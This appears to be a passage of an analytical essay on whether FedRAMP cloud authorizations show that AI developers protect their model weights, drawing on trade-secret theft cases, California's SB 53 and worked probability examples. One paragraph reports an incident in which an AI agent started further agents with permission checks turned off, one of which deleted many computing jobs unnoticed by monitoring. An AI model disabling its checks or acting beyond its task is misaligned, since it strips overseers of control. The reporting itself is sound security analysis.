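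Ding was sentenced on 1 September to one year less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The jury and the judge agreed that Ding stole trade secrets, which matters more to a buyer interested in security than whom he meant to help.

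The Justice Department identifies the source only as "Google's network", which is too vague to show whether the stolen material was within the authorization's scope. The chip design documents were probably outside it, since reading them brings no one closer to an agency's files. The software that coordinates the chips is a less clear case, because some of it may also run services that agencies use. But prosecutors described copying, not sabotage, and an assessor concerned with agency data would have had little reason to look for copying.

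Ding was also a customer of Google's cloud, at least in a small way, and stored files there that he had stolen from Google. As far as the trial evidence shows, the service kept other people out of those files, as a cloud service is supposed to do. A certified service could protect its customers' files in this way and still be used by an employee to hide his employer's documents.

Ding is the kind of insider that a developer at RAND's SL3 should be able to stop. But his success doesn't show that Google's weights were as exposed as the documents he took. Two thousand pages take up far less storage than a leading model's weights, so they can leave a company without producing much unusual traffic. Google may also have let far fewer people read its weights than its engineering documents. However, stolen weights are ready to run, whereas Ding would still have had to build his supercomputer.

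### F5's source code

F5, a security company, probably was not an authorized cloud vendor when it lost its source code to a state-sponsored group, so it is not a clear third example, even though many federal agencies use its products. The zeros in the Marketplace list suggest that no agency had authorized its cloud service even by May 2026. A listing doesn't imply authorization because FedRAMP also lists services that are still going through the process.

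F5 disclosed the intrusion on 15 October 2025 in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to SiliconANGLE's *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (2025), F5 had detected the group on 9 August and found that it had had long-term access to some of the company's systems. The stolen files included some of the source code for BIG-IP, a family of products that manage and protect traffic to an organization's applications, and information about BIG-IP flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. The files came from F5's BIG-IP development environment and its engineers' knowledge-sharing platforms, according to the F5 advisory quoted in *F5 Breach* (Underhill, 2025).

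Even if F5's cloud service had held an authorization, that authorization would probably not have covered these systems. Customers mainly install and run BIG-IP themselves. F5 assessed that the attack had not affected its cloud service, according to Daily Security Review's *F5 Admits Hackers Stole BIG-IP Source Code and Undisclosed Vulnerabilities*.

The government nevertheless treated the theft as an emergency. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates the defense of civilian federal networks, warned that the stolen code and notes could help an attacker find ways into F5's products. It ordered agencies to apply the latest updates by 22 October. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) asked every authorized cloud provider to check for affected F5 devices inside its authorization boundary and to deal with any it found by the same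 date. Providers with no such devices could ignore the rest of the message.

FedRAMP was concerned with where F5's loss could harm a certified service, and had no reason to investigate how F5 protected its code.

Copying F5's property was enough to put its federal customers' networks at risk. Lowenstein Sandler's *F5 Security Incident*, a law firm's note to clients, reports that independent reviewers found no evidence of tampering with F5's code or with the systems that build and release its software. The group took some information about how customers had set up their products, but CISA was worried about the code and the unfixed flaws.

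Stolen model weights could put agencies at risk in the same way to some extent, since a thief could experiment on the copy before attacking the agencies' chatbot. But the F5 thieves had a much bigger advantage because they obtained the engineers' own notes on known weaknesses, which model weights don't include. A theft that also included a developer's internal test results would be closer to F5's loss, since those results might describe which attacks still worked.

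### The stolen signing key

A 2023 theft from Microsoft shows how a vendor that loses its own secret can directly expose agency data to theft. The main account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, interviewed 20 organizations for the review, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

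In May and June 2023, a group that the Board linked to China's government got into the Exchange Online mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the U.S. ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

It did this with a Microsoft signing key. When someone logs in to a cloud service, the service gives their computer a token, a digital pass that proves who they are. The provider uses a signing key to mark each token as genuine, so a thief with a copy of the key can issue tokens in other people's names. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021, but ran into difficulties and delayed. A separate flaw in Microsoft's authentication system made the key work for business and government accounts too, which gave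 the group access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

Like model weights, a signing key is the vendor's own file, and a thief can use a copy while the vendor still has the original. The thefts hurt different people, because a thief with the weights can run the developer's model, while a thief with this key could read the Commerce Secretary's mail. A provider may keep such a key in a system that never handles agency data, so it matters that FedRAMP's scope rule also covers systems likely to affect that data.

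Even that broader test might have missed this key. An engineer deciding in 2022 which systems could affect the government's email might reasonably have left out an old key for consumer accounts, since it was not supposed to work on government mailboxes. A provider can judge what is "likely" only from what it believes about its own systems, and Microsoft was wrong about what this key could do. An AI developer could make a similar mistake if, for example, a forgotten research account could still log in to the servers that run an agency's chatbot.

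This is a good argument for including login systems and keys in the scope even when their connection to agency data seems remote. Including them would help protect weights wherever the same login system controls access to both the weights and agency data. It is a weaker argument for including every system that holds weights, because a thief can't use stolen weights to log in as someone else.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. It noticed unusual access to its mail on 15 June 2023, and an alert its staff had written went off the next day. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium service. Microsoft realized on 26 June that the intruders were using its own key, and then investigated 46 hypotheses about what had happened. When the Board finished its report in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the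 key. It is therefore impossible to establish which system the key came from or whether an assessor had examined that system.

This history suggests that a developer's customers are unlikely to discover that its weights were stolen. State could detect the thieves because they used the stolen key on State's mailboxes. Someone who steals weights can run them on private computers, where the developer's customers would see nothing unusual. The developer would have to notice the weights being copied, and Microsoft did not notice when someone copied its key, which the Board compared to the crown jewels.

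The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. It found that other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. It also recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create a process for special reviews of authorized services after especially serious incidents. FedRAMP presumably had no effective way to reopen an authorization after such an incident, since the Board saw a need to recommend one.

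### How much can a few cases prove?

The Microsoft and Google cases show that an authorized vendor can lose its own secrets, though one clear case would have been enough. The F5 case is not evidence for this because F5 probably had no authorization.

The cases don't show that authorization is useless, or that authorized vendors fare worse than others. All of them are examples of companies that lost something, so they cannot give a rate. To find out whether authorization goes along with fewer losses, one would need to know how many authorized vendors lost secrets and how many did not, and the same two numbers for similar vendors without an authorization. The following figures are invented:

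| | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized vendors that lost secrets | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |
| Similar vendors without authorization that lost secrets | 40 of 500 (8%) | 5 of 500 (1%) |

Authorized vendors lose their secrets a quarter as often as other vendors in the first scenario and twice as often in the second. The same ten authorized vendors appear in the news in both, so someone who read only about them could not tell which scenario was real.

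Real theft rates would also be hard to interpret. Authorized vendors include some of the largest technology companies, where spies have more to steal. These vendors might suffer more thefts than small companies even if FedRAMP's requirements helped them considerably.

Some losses are also much more likely than others to become public. Outsiders know about Ding because prosecutors put him on trial, and about the signing key because a federal agency was monitoring its own mailboxes. A small private company that lost its code might never find out, or might keep quiet. A list of publicly known thefts will therefore tend to overrepresent large companies with government customers, the companies most likely to have an authorization.

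State-backed groups carried out three of these four thefts, and losing a secret to an intelligence service is weaker evidence of bad security than losing it to a less capable attacker. Microsoft reported that one of these groups, Midnight Blizzard, increased some parts of its attack as much as tenfold between January and February 2024. State backing does not fully excuse the vendors, though. Midnight Blizzard started with an old test account, and the Board blamed the 2023 email theft on a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

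A comparison within a single company would be more informative than these cases. Suppose a developer counted how often its secrets had leaked over the same five years from systems inside the assessment scope and from similar systems outside it. The company's size and its appeal to spies would be largely the same for both groups, although the groups might hold secrets of different value. A much lower rate inside the scope would be some evidence that the assessed protections work, and would give the developer a reason to extend them to the computers that store its weights.

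## Is citing an authorization for weight security a category error?

The thefts at Microsoft and Google show that an authorization does not prove a vendor keeps its own secrets safe. But AI developers may not be claiming that it does. They often mention authorizations when they sell to agencies, but seem to do so rarely, if at all, when they explain how they protect their weights.

### Who cites FedRAMP, and for what

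A developer can make two claims about security that are easy to confuse. The sales claim is that agencies may use a product because it is part of a service that FedRAMP has certified. The safety claim is that the developer protects its weights against theft. If a thief copied the developer's newest model from a research cluster, the safety claim would be false, but the sales claim would be as true as before.

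Anthropic's sales page, *Claude for government*, mentions FedRAMP throughout. It offers agencies "an assessed package" to build on, lists which Anthropic products run in a FedRAMP High environment, and says the company is seeking a Moderate authorization for Claude Enterprise through 20x. It does not discuss the security of model weights. Neither does OpenAI's April announcement, which promises that agencies will no longer have to choose between advanced AI and "trusted deployment environments". "Trusted" there describes the place where an agency uses the product.

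An earlier Anthropic announcement, about Claude's availability in Amazon's government cloud, comes closer to a general claim about security. Anthropic wrote that FedRAMP High and two Defense Department levels "represent the highest levels of cloud security certification" for unclassified information. This may rank the certifications fairly, but a hurried reader could take it as a claim about how well Anthropic protects Claude.

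Anthropic's safety documents discuss weights quite differently. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, describes what a thief should be unable to do. It never mentions FedRAMP or ATOs, and does not offer Anthropic's government customers as evidence. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to design new biological weapons, it recommends that all developers have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but Anthropic explicitly declines to promise that it will meet this standard alone.

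Anthropic also doesn't mention FedRAMP in its transparency hub, where it reports on its voluntary commitments. It cites its certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and mentions "two-party controls" on its models. In a more detailed list of planned protections from October 2024, Anthropic said it intended to give staff only temporary access to weights, with another employee's approval, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It named ISO 27001, which private companies commonly use, as its outside standard for managing security risks.

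Amazon comes closest to using its government business as evidence. In the main text of its *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, Amazon introduces its security measures by describing its cloud as "backed by the trust of our millions of customers", including governments, and promises to build protections for its most capable models on practices that already apply across the company. The main text does not name FedRAMP or ATOs, even though Amazon sells certified cloud services.

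The appeal to customers is weak because a government customer mainly needs to know how Amazon protects the customer's data and has little reason to ask about Amazon's own models. The appeal to company-wide practices is better because those practices, if Amazon applies them as it describes, would cover systems that no FedRAMP assessor has examined.

Amazon also cites one federal certification that is relevant to its safety claim, because the certified service helps protect the weights. When Amazon develops models on its own cloud, it encrypts the model data and checkpoints, and the service that manages the encryption keys is certified under FIPS 140-2, a federal standard for cryptographic equipment.

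*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, from RAND (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), gives some indirect evidence about Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A footnote lists standards that inform the safety frameworks of those two companies and Anthropic. The list includes NIST's control catalog SP 800-53, the SOC 2 audit and RAND's own report on weights, but not FedRAMP. It may be incomplete, and it is out of date because Google DeepMind now has a newer framework, which the later version of METR's survey covers.

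In these documents, developers discuss FedRAMP and model weights in separate places. This does not prove that they have thought carefully about the difference, since different teams probably write for government buyers and for people worried about catastrophic risks. Other developers may have written something less careful. But the mistake seems more likely to come from readers. An investor or a journalist who sees "FedRAMP High" next to Claude's name might well infer that Anthropic's models are hard to steal.

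### The argument and its premises

A category error is the mistake of treating one kind of thing as if it were another, as someone would who asked how much Tuesday weighs. The argument that it is a category error to cite an ATO for weight security goes as follows:

1. An ATO is a decision about a federal information system.
2. The authorizing official makes it for the benefit of the agency and the people the agency serves.
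3. The decision is that a risk is acceptable.
4. Weight security is a claim about a different asset, the developer's weights. It covers every copy the developer means to keep private, and holds against a particular kind of attacker.

If all this is true, an ATO is not a claim that model weights are secure, and presenting it as a certificate of their security is a category error.

#### What the authorization is about

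Vendors usually cite a FedRAMP certification rather than an ATO, so premise 1 needs a small correction. FedRAMP certifies a cloud service offering, which belongs to the vendor. The argument still holds, because the service includes only some of the places where a developer keeps its weights.

The mismatch is especially clear for Claude for Government, which Anthropic tells customers to look for on the FedRAMP Marketplace under Palantir's name. Its authorization can't be cited to certify the security of Anthropic's weights, because it is based on an assessment of another company's environment.

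Anthropic writes on the same page that Amazon "authorizes each model separately" in its government cloud, which looks like a counterexample because it suggests that a model can itself be authorized. That authorization cannot be an ATO, because Amazon is a vendor, and it concerns only the model as Amazon serves it from that cloud. Amazon could approve the model without knowing where else Anthropic keeps the same weights. A better counterexample is a model that an agency runs on its own servers, because the ATO then covers a copy of the weights, though only that copy.

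Authorizing a product also does not establish that the government considers the company behind it trustworthy. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic says that courts have since ruled one such designation unlawful and upheld another, and that the designation does not apply to civilian agencies, which can still use the FedRAMP High product.

#### Whom it protects

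The wording of an ATO mentions harm to the nation, and FIPS 199 lets agencies count harm to others, but in both cases the harm has to come through the agency's own system or information. RAND's later work gives independent support for premise 2. Mitch and colleagues compared security regimes in several U.S. industries and found three reasons for creating them:

- Some regimes protect an industry from its weakest members. One careless utility, for example, can endanger a whole electric grid.
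- Others try to prevent catastrophes at places such as nuclear plants and chemical facilities. A breach there might hurt the public more than the company, so the company has too little reason to pay for adequate security.
- The rest protect sensitive data about users or the government. Mitch and colleagues put FedRAMP here, along with the program for contractors that handle classified information.

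They describe FedRAMP and similar regimes as a way for the government to extend its operations securely into the private sector, rather than as a response to a market failure. Weight theft is more like the nuclear and chemical cases, since most of the harm could fall on the public rather than the developer.

This classification is a summary of why regimes exist, and a regime can have benefits beyond its purpose. Mitch and colleagues themselves expect that each of the regimes they sketch for AI would reduce several kinds of risk. One of these is an extension of FedRAMP that would authorize developers rather than cloud services. They compare it with mandatory standards under a new law:

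| | FedRAMP extension for AI developers | Mandatory AI security standards |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that choose to do business with the federal government | All developers of high-risk general-purpose models |
| What the requirements depend on | Sensitivity of the data and impact | Risk, with protection against nation-states among the goals |
| Level of security expected | Medium | High |
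| Burden on industry | Medium | High |

Both are proposals. If FedRAMP already examined how developers protect themselves, there would be less need for the extension. Even the extension would tie its requirements to data sensitivity and impact. Mitch and colleagues also warn that these requirements might have to be fairly lenient, because developers could avoid strict ones by not selling to the government.

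#### What kind of verdict it is

Premise 3 best justifies the word "category". An ATO is a decision, which can be wise or foolish but not true or false. "No criminal group could steal these weights" is a factual claim, and one successful theft by a criminal group would disprove it.

A FedRAMP certification is not quite like this, because it is a finding that could be false. Someone who cites it as evidence of weight security is therefore citing the right kind of statement about the wrong subject. Strictly, that is a mistake about relevance rather than a category error, but it misleads people in the same way.

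Developers make their own decisions that resemble an ATO. Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The report describes the protections in place, assesses the remaining risk, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision. Like an authorizing official, they can accept a serious risk if they think the benefits are worth it.

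In Anthropic's similar process, the protections for the weights are part of the evidence, and the decision to go ahead comes afterwards. It would be a mistake to infer that the weights are safe merely because the chief executive approved the report. An agency's decision to accept the risk of using a chatbot gives even less reason to infer this.

#### Every copy, and which attacker

"Every copy" in premise 4 may sound too demanding, but a thief needs only one. Suppose a developer has two copies of its weights. The chance that someone will steal the copy that serves agencies is 1 percent a year, and the chance for a copy on a research cluster is 10 percent. (The numbers are invented.) If the two risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is:

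1 − (0.99 × 0.90) = 0.109, or about 10.9 percent

Perfectly securing the copy that serves agencies would lower the chance of model theft only to 10 percent. A developer could therefore spend heavily on its certified service and barely change that chance.

Some developers don't say which attackers they have in mind. In its survey of safety frameworks, METR defines weight security broadly, as measures to keep "unauthorized actors" from the weights. Amazon similarly promises in its framework to prevent unauthorized access, without specifying how capable an attacker might be.

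Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025) introduced protections intended partly to stop people from stealing its model weights. That same month, the company changed its policy so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the misuse it worried about most was more likely to come from people tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards.

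One can disagree with that reasoning, and the change clearly weakened the promise, but an outsider who reads it knows which thieves the standard does not cover. Premise 4 therefore describes a complete claim about weight security, and some of the claims developers publish are incomplete. Their incompleteness does not strengthen the case for citing an ATO, which covers at most some of the copies and does not specify an attacker.

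### California's rule on unreleased weights

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, directly addresses weight security at large developers. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law's main duties apply to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

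These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, their cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", whether by insiders or outsiders. The Act thus treats copying as a threat in itself, whereas FedRAMP's scope rule mostly covers copying only when it endangers agency data.

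How much the two subjects overlap depends on the word "unreleased", which the Act does not define. It could mean the weights of models that the company has not yet released. Agencies cannot buy those models, so no certified service includes them, and there would be almost no overlap with FedRAMP. Under this reading, GPT-5.6's weights would have counted as unreleased while OpenAI was still training it.

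Even on this reading, a federal laboratory testing an unreleased model is a borderline case. The Act defines deploying a model as making it available to others for use, but excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a model could still be unreleased while the laboratory tests it. In practice the weights may never leave the company. Anthropic, for example, gives outside evaluators access over the internet instead of a copy.

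Alternatively, "unreleased" could describe the weights rather than the model. The weights behind ChatGPT and Claude would then still count as unreleased, because customers can use the models but cannot download them. This reading seems at least as natural, and it better fits the Act's concern with catastrophic risk, since losing the weights is no less dangerous once customers can use the model. Both the Act and FedRAMP would then cover the copy that serves agencies, and the Act would also cover every other copy.

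On either reading, "we have a FedRAMP certification" would be a poor answer to California's question. It might also violate the Act, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that implied its certification covered weights no assessor had examined would need to rely on that exception.

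The same developer could properly cite the controls that FedRAMP uses. The Act also requires developers to explain how their frameworks incorporate national and international standards, and a developer could answer that it applies SP 800-53 to the machines that store its weights. That claim would be about the right machines, and it could be false.

The Act does not certify weight security either. It requires companies to describe and follow their practices, but does not set a minimum level of protection. A company can leave details out of the published description to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, as long as it explains the kind of information it removed and keeps the full version for five years. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury, or leads to another harm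 that the Act covers. If a spy agency stole a model and used it quietly, the developer might never have to report the theft.

In December 2025, Anthropic announced a Frontier Compliance Framework for California law that covers how it protects its weights. It said its separate, voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to set out what it considers best practice. For a buyer worried about stolen weights, a framework of this kind is a much better starting point than a FedRAMP listing, because the company has to address weight security in it.

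### Evidence for something it does not assert

A defender of authorizations could accept all four premises and still object that people often use a document as evidence for something it does not assert. A receipt from a Cleveland gas station records a payment. It does not assert that the driver was in Cleveland on Monday, but a detective could reasonably use it as evidence that he was.

The objection is correct. An authorization is evidence of weight security if developers that protect their weights well are more likely to have one than those that don't, and the premises don't rule this out. To earn a certification, a company has to let an outsider test some of its systems, and it may well use the habits and tools that help it pass elsewhere too. It is therefore also a mistake to dismiss an authorization as a category error without looking further.

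The difference lies in what a developer does with the authorization. Here are three statements that a developer could make, all of them invented:

| Statement | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|
| "Our chatbot is FedRAMP certified, so agencies can consider it for their own systems." | A proper sales claim |
| "Our weights are secure, because our chatbot is FedRAMP certified." | An error, since the certification does not cover the weights as such |
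| "The login system that controls access to all our weights was in scope for our FedRAMP assessment, and the assessor tested it." | Indirect evidence, which an outsider could ask to check |

The last statement identifies something that the certified service and the weights have in common, and gives a buyer a reason to think that at least one route to the weights is harder to use. It is not a certificate either, because the assessor might have tested the login system thoroughly without considering an employee who logs in properly and copies the weights.

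Treating an authorization as a certificate of weight security is therefore a category error, however good the assessment behind it. An authorization can still reasonably be treated as indirect evidence, which leaves the question of how strong that evidence is.

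## When is an authorization partly informative?

The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often well-protected developers hold a certification than badly protected ones do. Nobody seems to have counted either group. Hypothetical numbers can still show roughly how much a buyer should change their opinion, and which facts about a certification would justify a larger change.

### How far to update

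Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a developer's weights would withstand a year of attempts by a well-known criminal group. Before hearing about any certification, the buyer puts the chance at 20 percent. Suppose also that 90 percent of developers whose weights would withstand the group have a FedRAMP certification, and that 60 percent of the others have one too. (All three numbers are invented.) Out of 100 such developers, the buyer should expect:

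| | Weights would withstand the group | Weights would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| Not certified | 2 | 32 | 34 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 66 certified developers, 18 (about 27 percent) would keep their weights. The certification should therefore raise the buyer's estimate from 20 percent to about 27 percent, but the buyer should still expect the criminals to succeed.

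If well-protected and poorly protected developers held certifications equally often, 20 percent of certified developers would be well protected, the same share as among all developers, and the buyer would learn nothing from a certification. This may be nearly the case for protection against some attackers, because developers get certified to sell to agencies, and a company can want government customers whether or not it guards its research computers well.

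Only the ratio between the two rates affects the estimate for a certified developer. Here it is 90 to 60, or 1.5. Rates of 30 and 20 percent would give the same estimate of 27 percent. The ratio would have to be above 4 for the estimate to show that the weights would more likely than not hold.

A missing certification is harder to interpret. If 90 percent of well-protected developers and 60 percent of the others are certified, only 2 of the 34 uncertified developers are well protected, so the buyer's estimate of the chance that a developer is well protected should fall from 20 percent to about 6 percent. If the rates are 30 and 20 percent, it should fall only to about 18 percent. The lower rates are probably more realistic, because a developer can have commercial reasons to go without certification, such as selling to agencies through another company's cloud. A missing certification is therefore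 probably only weak evidence of poor protection.

A buyer's starting estimate depends on the attacker. Against a top intelligence service, it might be 1 percent, and a ratio of 1.5 would raise it only to about 1.5 percent.

A buyer who learns more about a particular certification can sometimes justify a higher ratio. Five facts would help: the certified service includes the weights it runs, the same security systems guard the other copies of the weights, an independent assessor tested those systems, the monitoring is current, and the developer itself holds the certification.

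### What the assessment reached

If the assessment scope includes the weights that serve agencies, the assessor had reason to examine the machines that hold at least one copy of them. For example, the assessor would have looked at who can log in to those machines and whether their storage is encrypted. The scope will usually include these weights when the product is a chatbot that the developer runs itself.

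An authorization does not show that a model's weights are protected if the certified product passes its requests to a model that another company hosts. Even within the authorization's scope, protection can be uneven. FedRAMP (2026) allows parts of a service to have different security categories, depending on the information they handle or affect. A storage system that holds weights but no agency data could therefore have lighter protection than the database of agencies' conversations.

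Shared systems matter more because they allow a test of one copy to provide evidence about the others. Suppose researchers log in to a developer's research cluster through the same sign-on system that administrators use for its chatbot's servers, the same security team monitors the logs from both, and the same build system controls what software runs on both. An assessor who finds that stolen passwords don't work on the chatbot's servers then also learns something about the research cluster.

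Sharing also allows one flaw to expose every copy. For example, a single stolen signing key gave attackers access to mailboxes across Microsoft's email service. A buyer should therefore care more about the quality of the test when the developer shares these systems widely.

Exceptions are the most likely way for this condition to fail. In its May 2025 report on the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work it still had to do. The company disclosed an example of an exception in August 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use was not being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of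 them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic noticed the deletion but did not notice that the agents were running.

Nobody stole anything, and Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, though it has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company has since added blocks that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its automated monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters. An assessor could have found excellent logging on a chatbot's servers that month and been wrong to assume that cluster's logging was as good.

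A shared system can also fail to cover new infrastructure as a company grows. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect partly because it keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. If a developer starts training in a new data center in June, a January test of the developer's sign-on system is evidence about that data center only if the developer has connected the data center to that system.

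### Who tested it, and how recently

FedRAMP's guidance for assessors distinguishes verification, which determines whether the provider did what it documented, from validation, which determines whether the result is what the provider intended. Assessors must examine the running service for both, because documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works".

Suppose a developer writes that two people must approve any copying of the weights. An assessor would verify this by checking that the approval system is switched on, and might validate it by trying to copy a file with only one approval. A developer that had only described the rule could believe it was enforced and still fail the second check.

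An assessor's test is much less informative if it covered only the paths to agency data, or if the assessor relied on the provider's own account, as FedRAMP's reviewers did with GCC High. The provider normally chooses and pays the assessor, which is another reason to ask what the assessor tried.

Class A is a special case because it can rest on a SOC 2 report from the past 12 months. The provider must also address seven Key Security Indicators, including ones on restricting network traffic and replacing passwords. It may, but need not, ask a FedRAMP-recognized assessor to check its package before applying. The Class A rules include one on annual independent assessments, so a fuller check may come later.

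FedRAMP does not accept the SOC 2 report as a way to reach the higher classes. For a buyer interested in weights, the report may still be more useful than a FedRAMP assessment if the auditor examined research systems that the assessment would leave out. The buyer would have to read the report to see which systems the auditor examined.

Any of these tests becomes less informative with age, because a developer can add models, staff and data centers within months. Under FedRAMP's rules, if an initial independent assessment is more than nine months old, the provider can't refresh it by having an assessor review only what has changed. After certification, providers must submit quarterly reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

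But the checks behind the statement "we are under continuous monitoring" can vary widely in value. In the July 2026 contact test, FedRAMP emailed every provider a link to a form and gave them a week to complete it. The form asked for an email address, two identifying codes, and confirmation that the provider knew about certain new rules and would adopt some of them. In all, 652 services passed and 10 failed.

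This test is useful in an emergency, but almost every service passed, so passing could hardly distinguish good security from bad. Suppose 20 percent of all 662 services were well protected (another invented number) and all ten failures were among the badly protected ones, which is the most favorable assumption for the test. Passing would still raise the estimated chance that a service is well protected only from 20 percent to 20.3 percent.

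Scanning for known software flaws is a more relevant check, but it can also be out of date. In June 2026 FedRAMP wrote that the monthly scanning process that most services with the older Rev5 certification followed was "insufficient" for the government's new approach to fixing flaws. Stricter rules become mandatory on 7 December 2026, and a provider that misses that deadline can keep its certification under a corrective action plan until 7 March 2027. A service could therefore be certified and monitored monthly for most of 2026 while falling short of what FedRAMP thought necessary.

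### Whose certification it is

When a developer itself holds the certification, the assessor has examined some of the developer's own staff, procedures and machines. A company that keeps good access records for one product may well keep them for others.

Claude for Government runs under Palantir's certification, which is weaker evidence about Anthropic. In the May 2025 report, Anthropic required third parties that host its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders, audit logs and approval for access. A host's certification is some evidence that it can meet these requirements for the copy it holds, but almost none about the copies in Anthropic's research clusters.

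The developer's name on the listing may also be weaker evidence of weight security than it seems. In a large company, the cloud division that earned the certification and the laboratory that trains the models can have separate networks, managers and habits. Google very probably held its own authorizations the whole time Linwei Ding was copying its chip documents.

### Four places to steal from

A second calculation shows why shared systems matter so much. Suppose a developer keeps copies of its weights in four places, with these invented risks of theft in any one year:

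- 1 percent on the certified servers that agencies use;
- 2 percent on the servers for commercial customers;
- 5 percent in the storage system for saved copies;
- 10 percent on the research cluster.

If the risks are independent, the chance that someone steals at least one copy is:

1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.170, or about 17.0 percent

Now suppose the work that goes into certification halves the risk on the servers that agencies use, from 1 percent to 0.5:

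1 − (0.995 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.166, or about 16.6 percent

The total barely moves, but it falls much further if the same effort reaches other places:

| Where the risk of theft halves | Chance of losing at least one copy in a year |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 17.0% |
| Certified servers only | 16.6% |
| Research cluster only | 12.4% |
| All four places | 8.8% |

The last row shows what a developer might achieve if it improved a sign-on system that guarded every copy of the weights. This result is optimistic because a better login does little to stop an employee with permission to read them.

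Real risks would not be independent either, because a thief who breaks into one place often learns how to break into another. In the extreme case, every break-in at the three safer places would happen in a year when thieves also broke into the research cluster. The total risk would then be only 10 percent, and improving the certified servers alone wouldn't lower it.

### Questions to ask

Someone who meets the claim that a developer's weights are safe because it has a federal authorization can ask:

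- **Which service?** Get the exact name on the FedRAMP Marketplace, the class, and the company that holds the certification.
- **Which copies?** Ask where the developer keeps its weights, which of those places the assessor examined, and which of the others use the same sign-on, logging and build systems.
- **Which attacker?** "Unauthorized users" is too vague. A useful answer would mention criminal groups, employees or foreign intelligence services, and admit which of them could probably succeed.
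- **Who tested it?** Ask who the assessor was, what they tried to do, and what they failed to stop or could not check.
- **When?** Ask for the date of the test, and whether the developer has since added a model, a data center or a large number of people with access.

An agency can answer some of these questions from the certification package. FedRAMP expects assessors' summaries to cover what they examined and how, what evidence they relied on, where a measure failed, and what remained in dispute. The assessor must also verify that the provider has not changed the meaning of the summaries it includes in the package. Nobody performs that check on a sales presentation, so a buyer outside government should ask for the assessor's own words.

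The question about attackers will usually be the hardest to answer from a FedRAMP package, because control baselines are a poor guide to attackers in general. To answer it, a reader needs documents whose analysis starts from the weights.

### Assessments against a named attacker

The most direct evidence would be an independent test of whether a particular kind of attacker could steal the weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a *Financial Times* story of 4 December about reviews of this kind at the two companies. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale, which is too low to reliably stop skilled government hackers.

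This answers the question about attackers much better than any FedRAMP class does. But it became public through unnamed sources, so outsiders can't check which copies the reviewers examined or how they tested them. The two companies also have quite different federal credentials. OpenAI has its own Class C certification, while Anthropic's government product runs under Palantir's Class D. A buyer who had ranked the companies by class would have expected a difference that the reviews apparently did not find, though two companies are too few to establish a pattern.

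Anthropic's May 2025 report listed the attackers its ASL-3 protections were meant to stop, including activist hackers, organized criminals, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and "basic insiders", but excluded nation-state attackers. Its August 2026 Risk Report still excluded sophisticated insiders and states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. The company added that no leading developer currently meets the standard of protecting against them. This admission is fairly credible because a company has little to gain from telling customers which attackers it can't stop.

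Anthropic also said that by May 2025 it had added more than 100 controls, including preliminary limits on outgoing data and the temporary, two-person access to weights that it had planned the year before. The August 2026 report listed ten controls on weights, including these two and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. However, rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten, so readers can't tell which six have limitations or how serious the limitations are.

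### The EU Code of Practice

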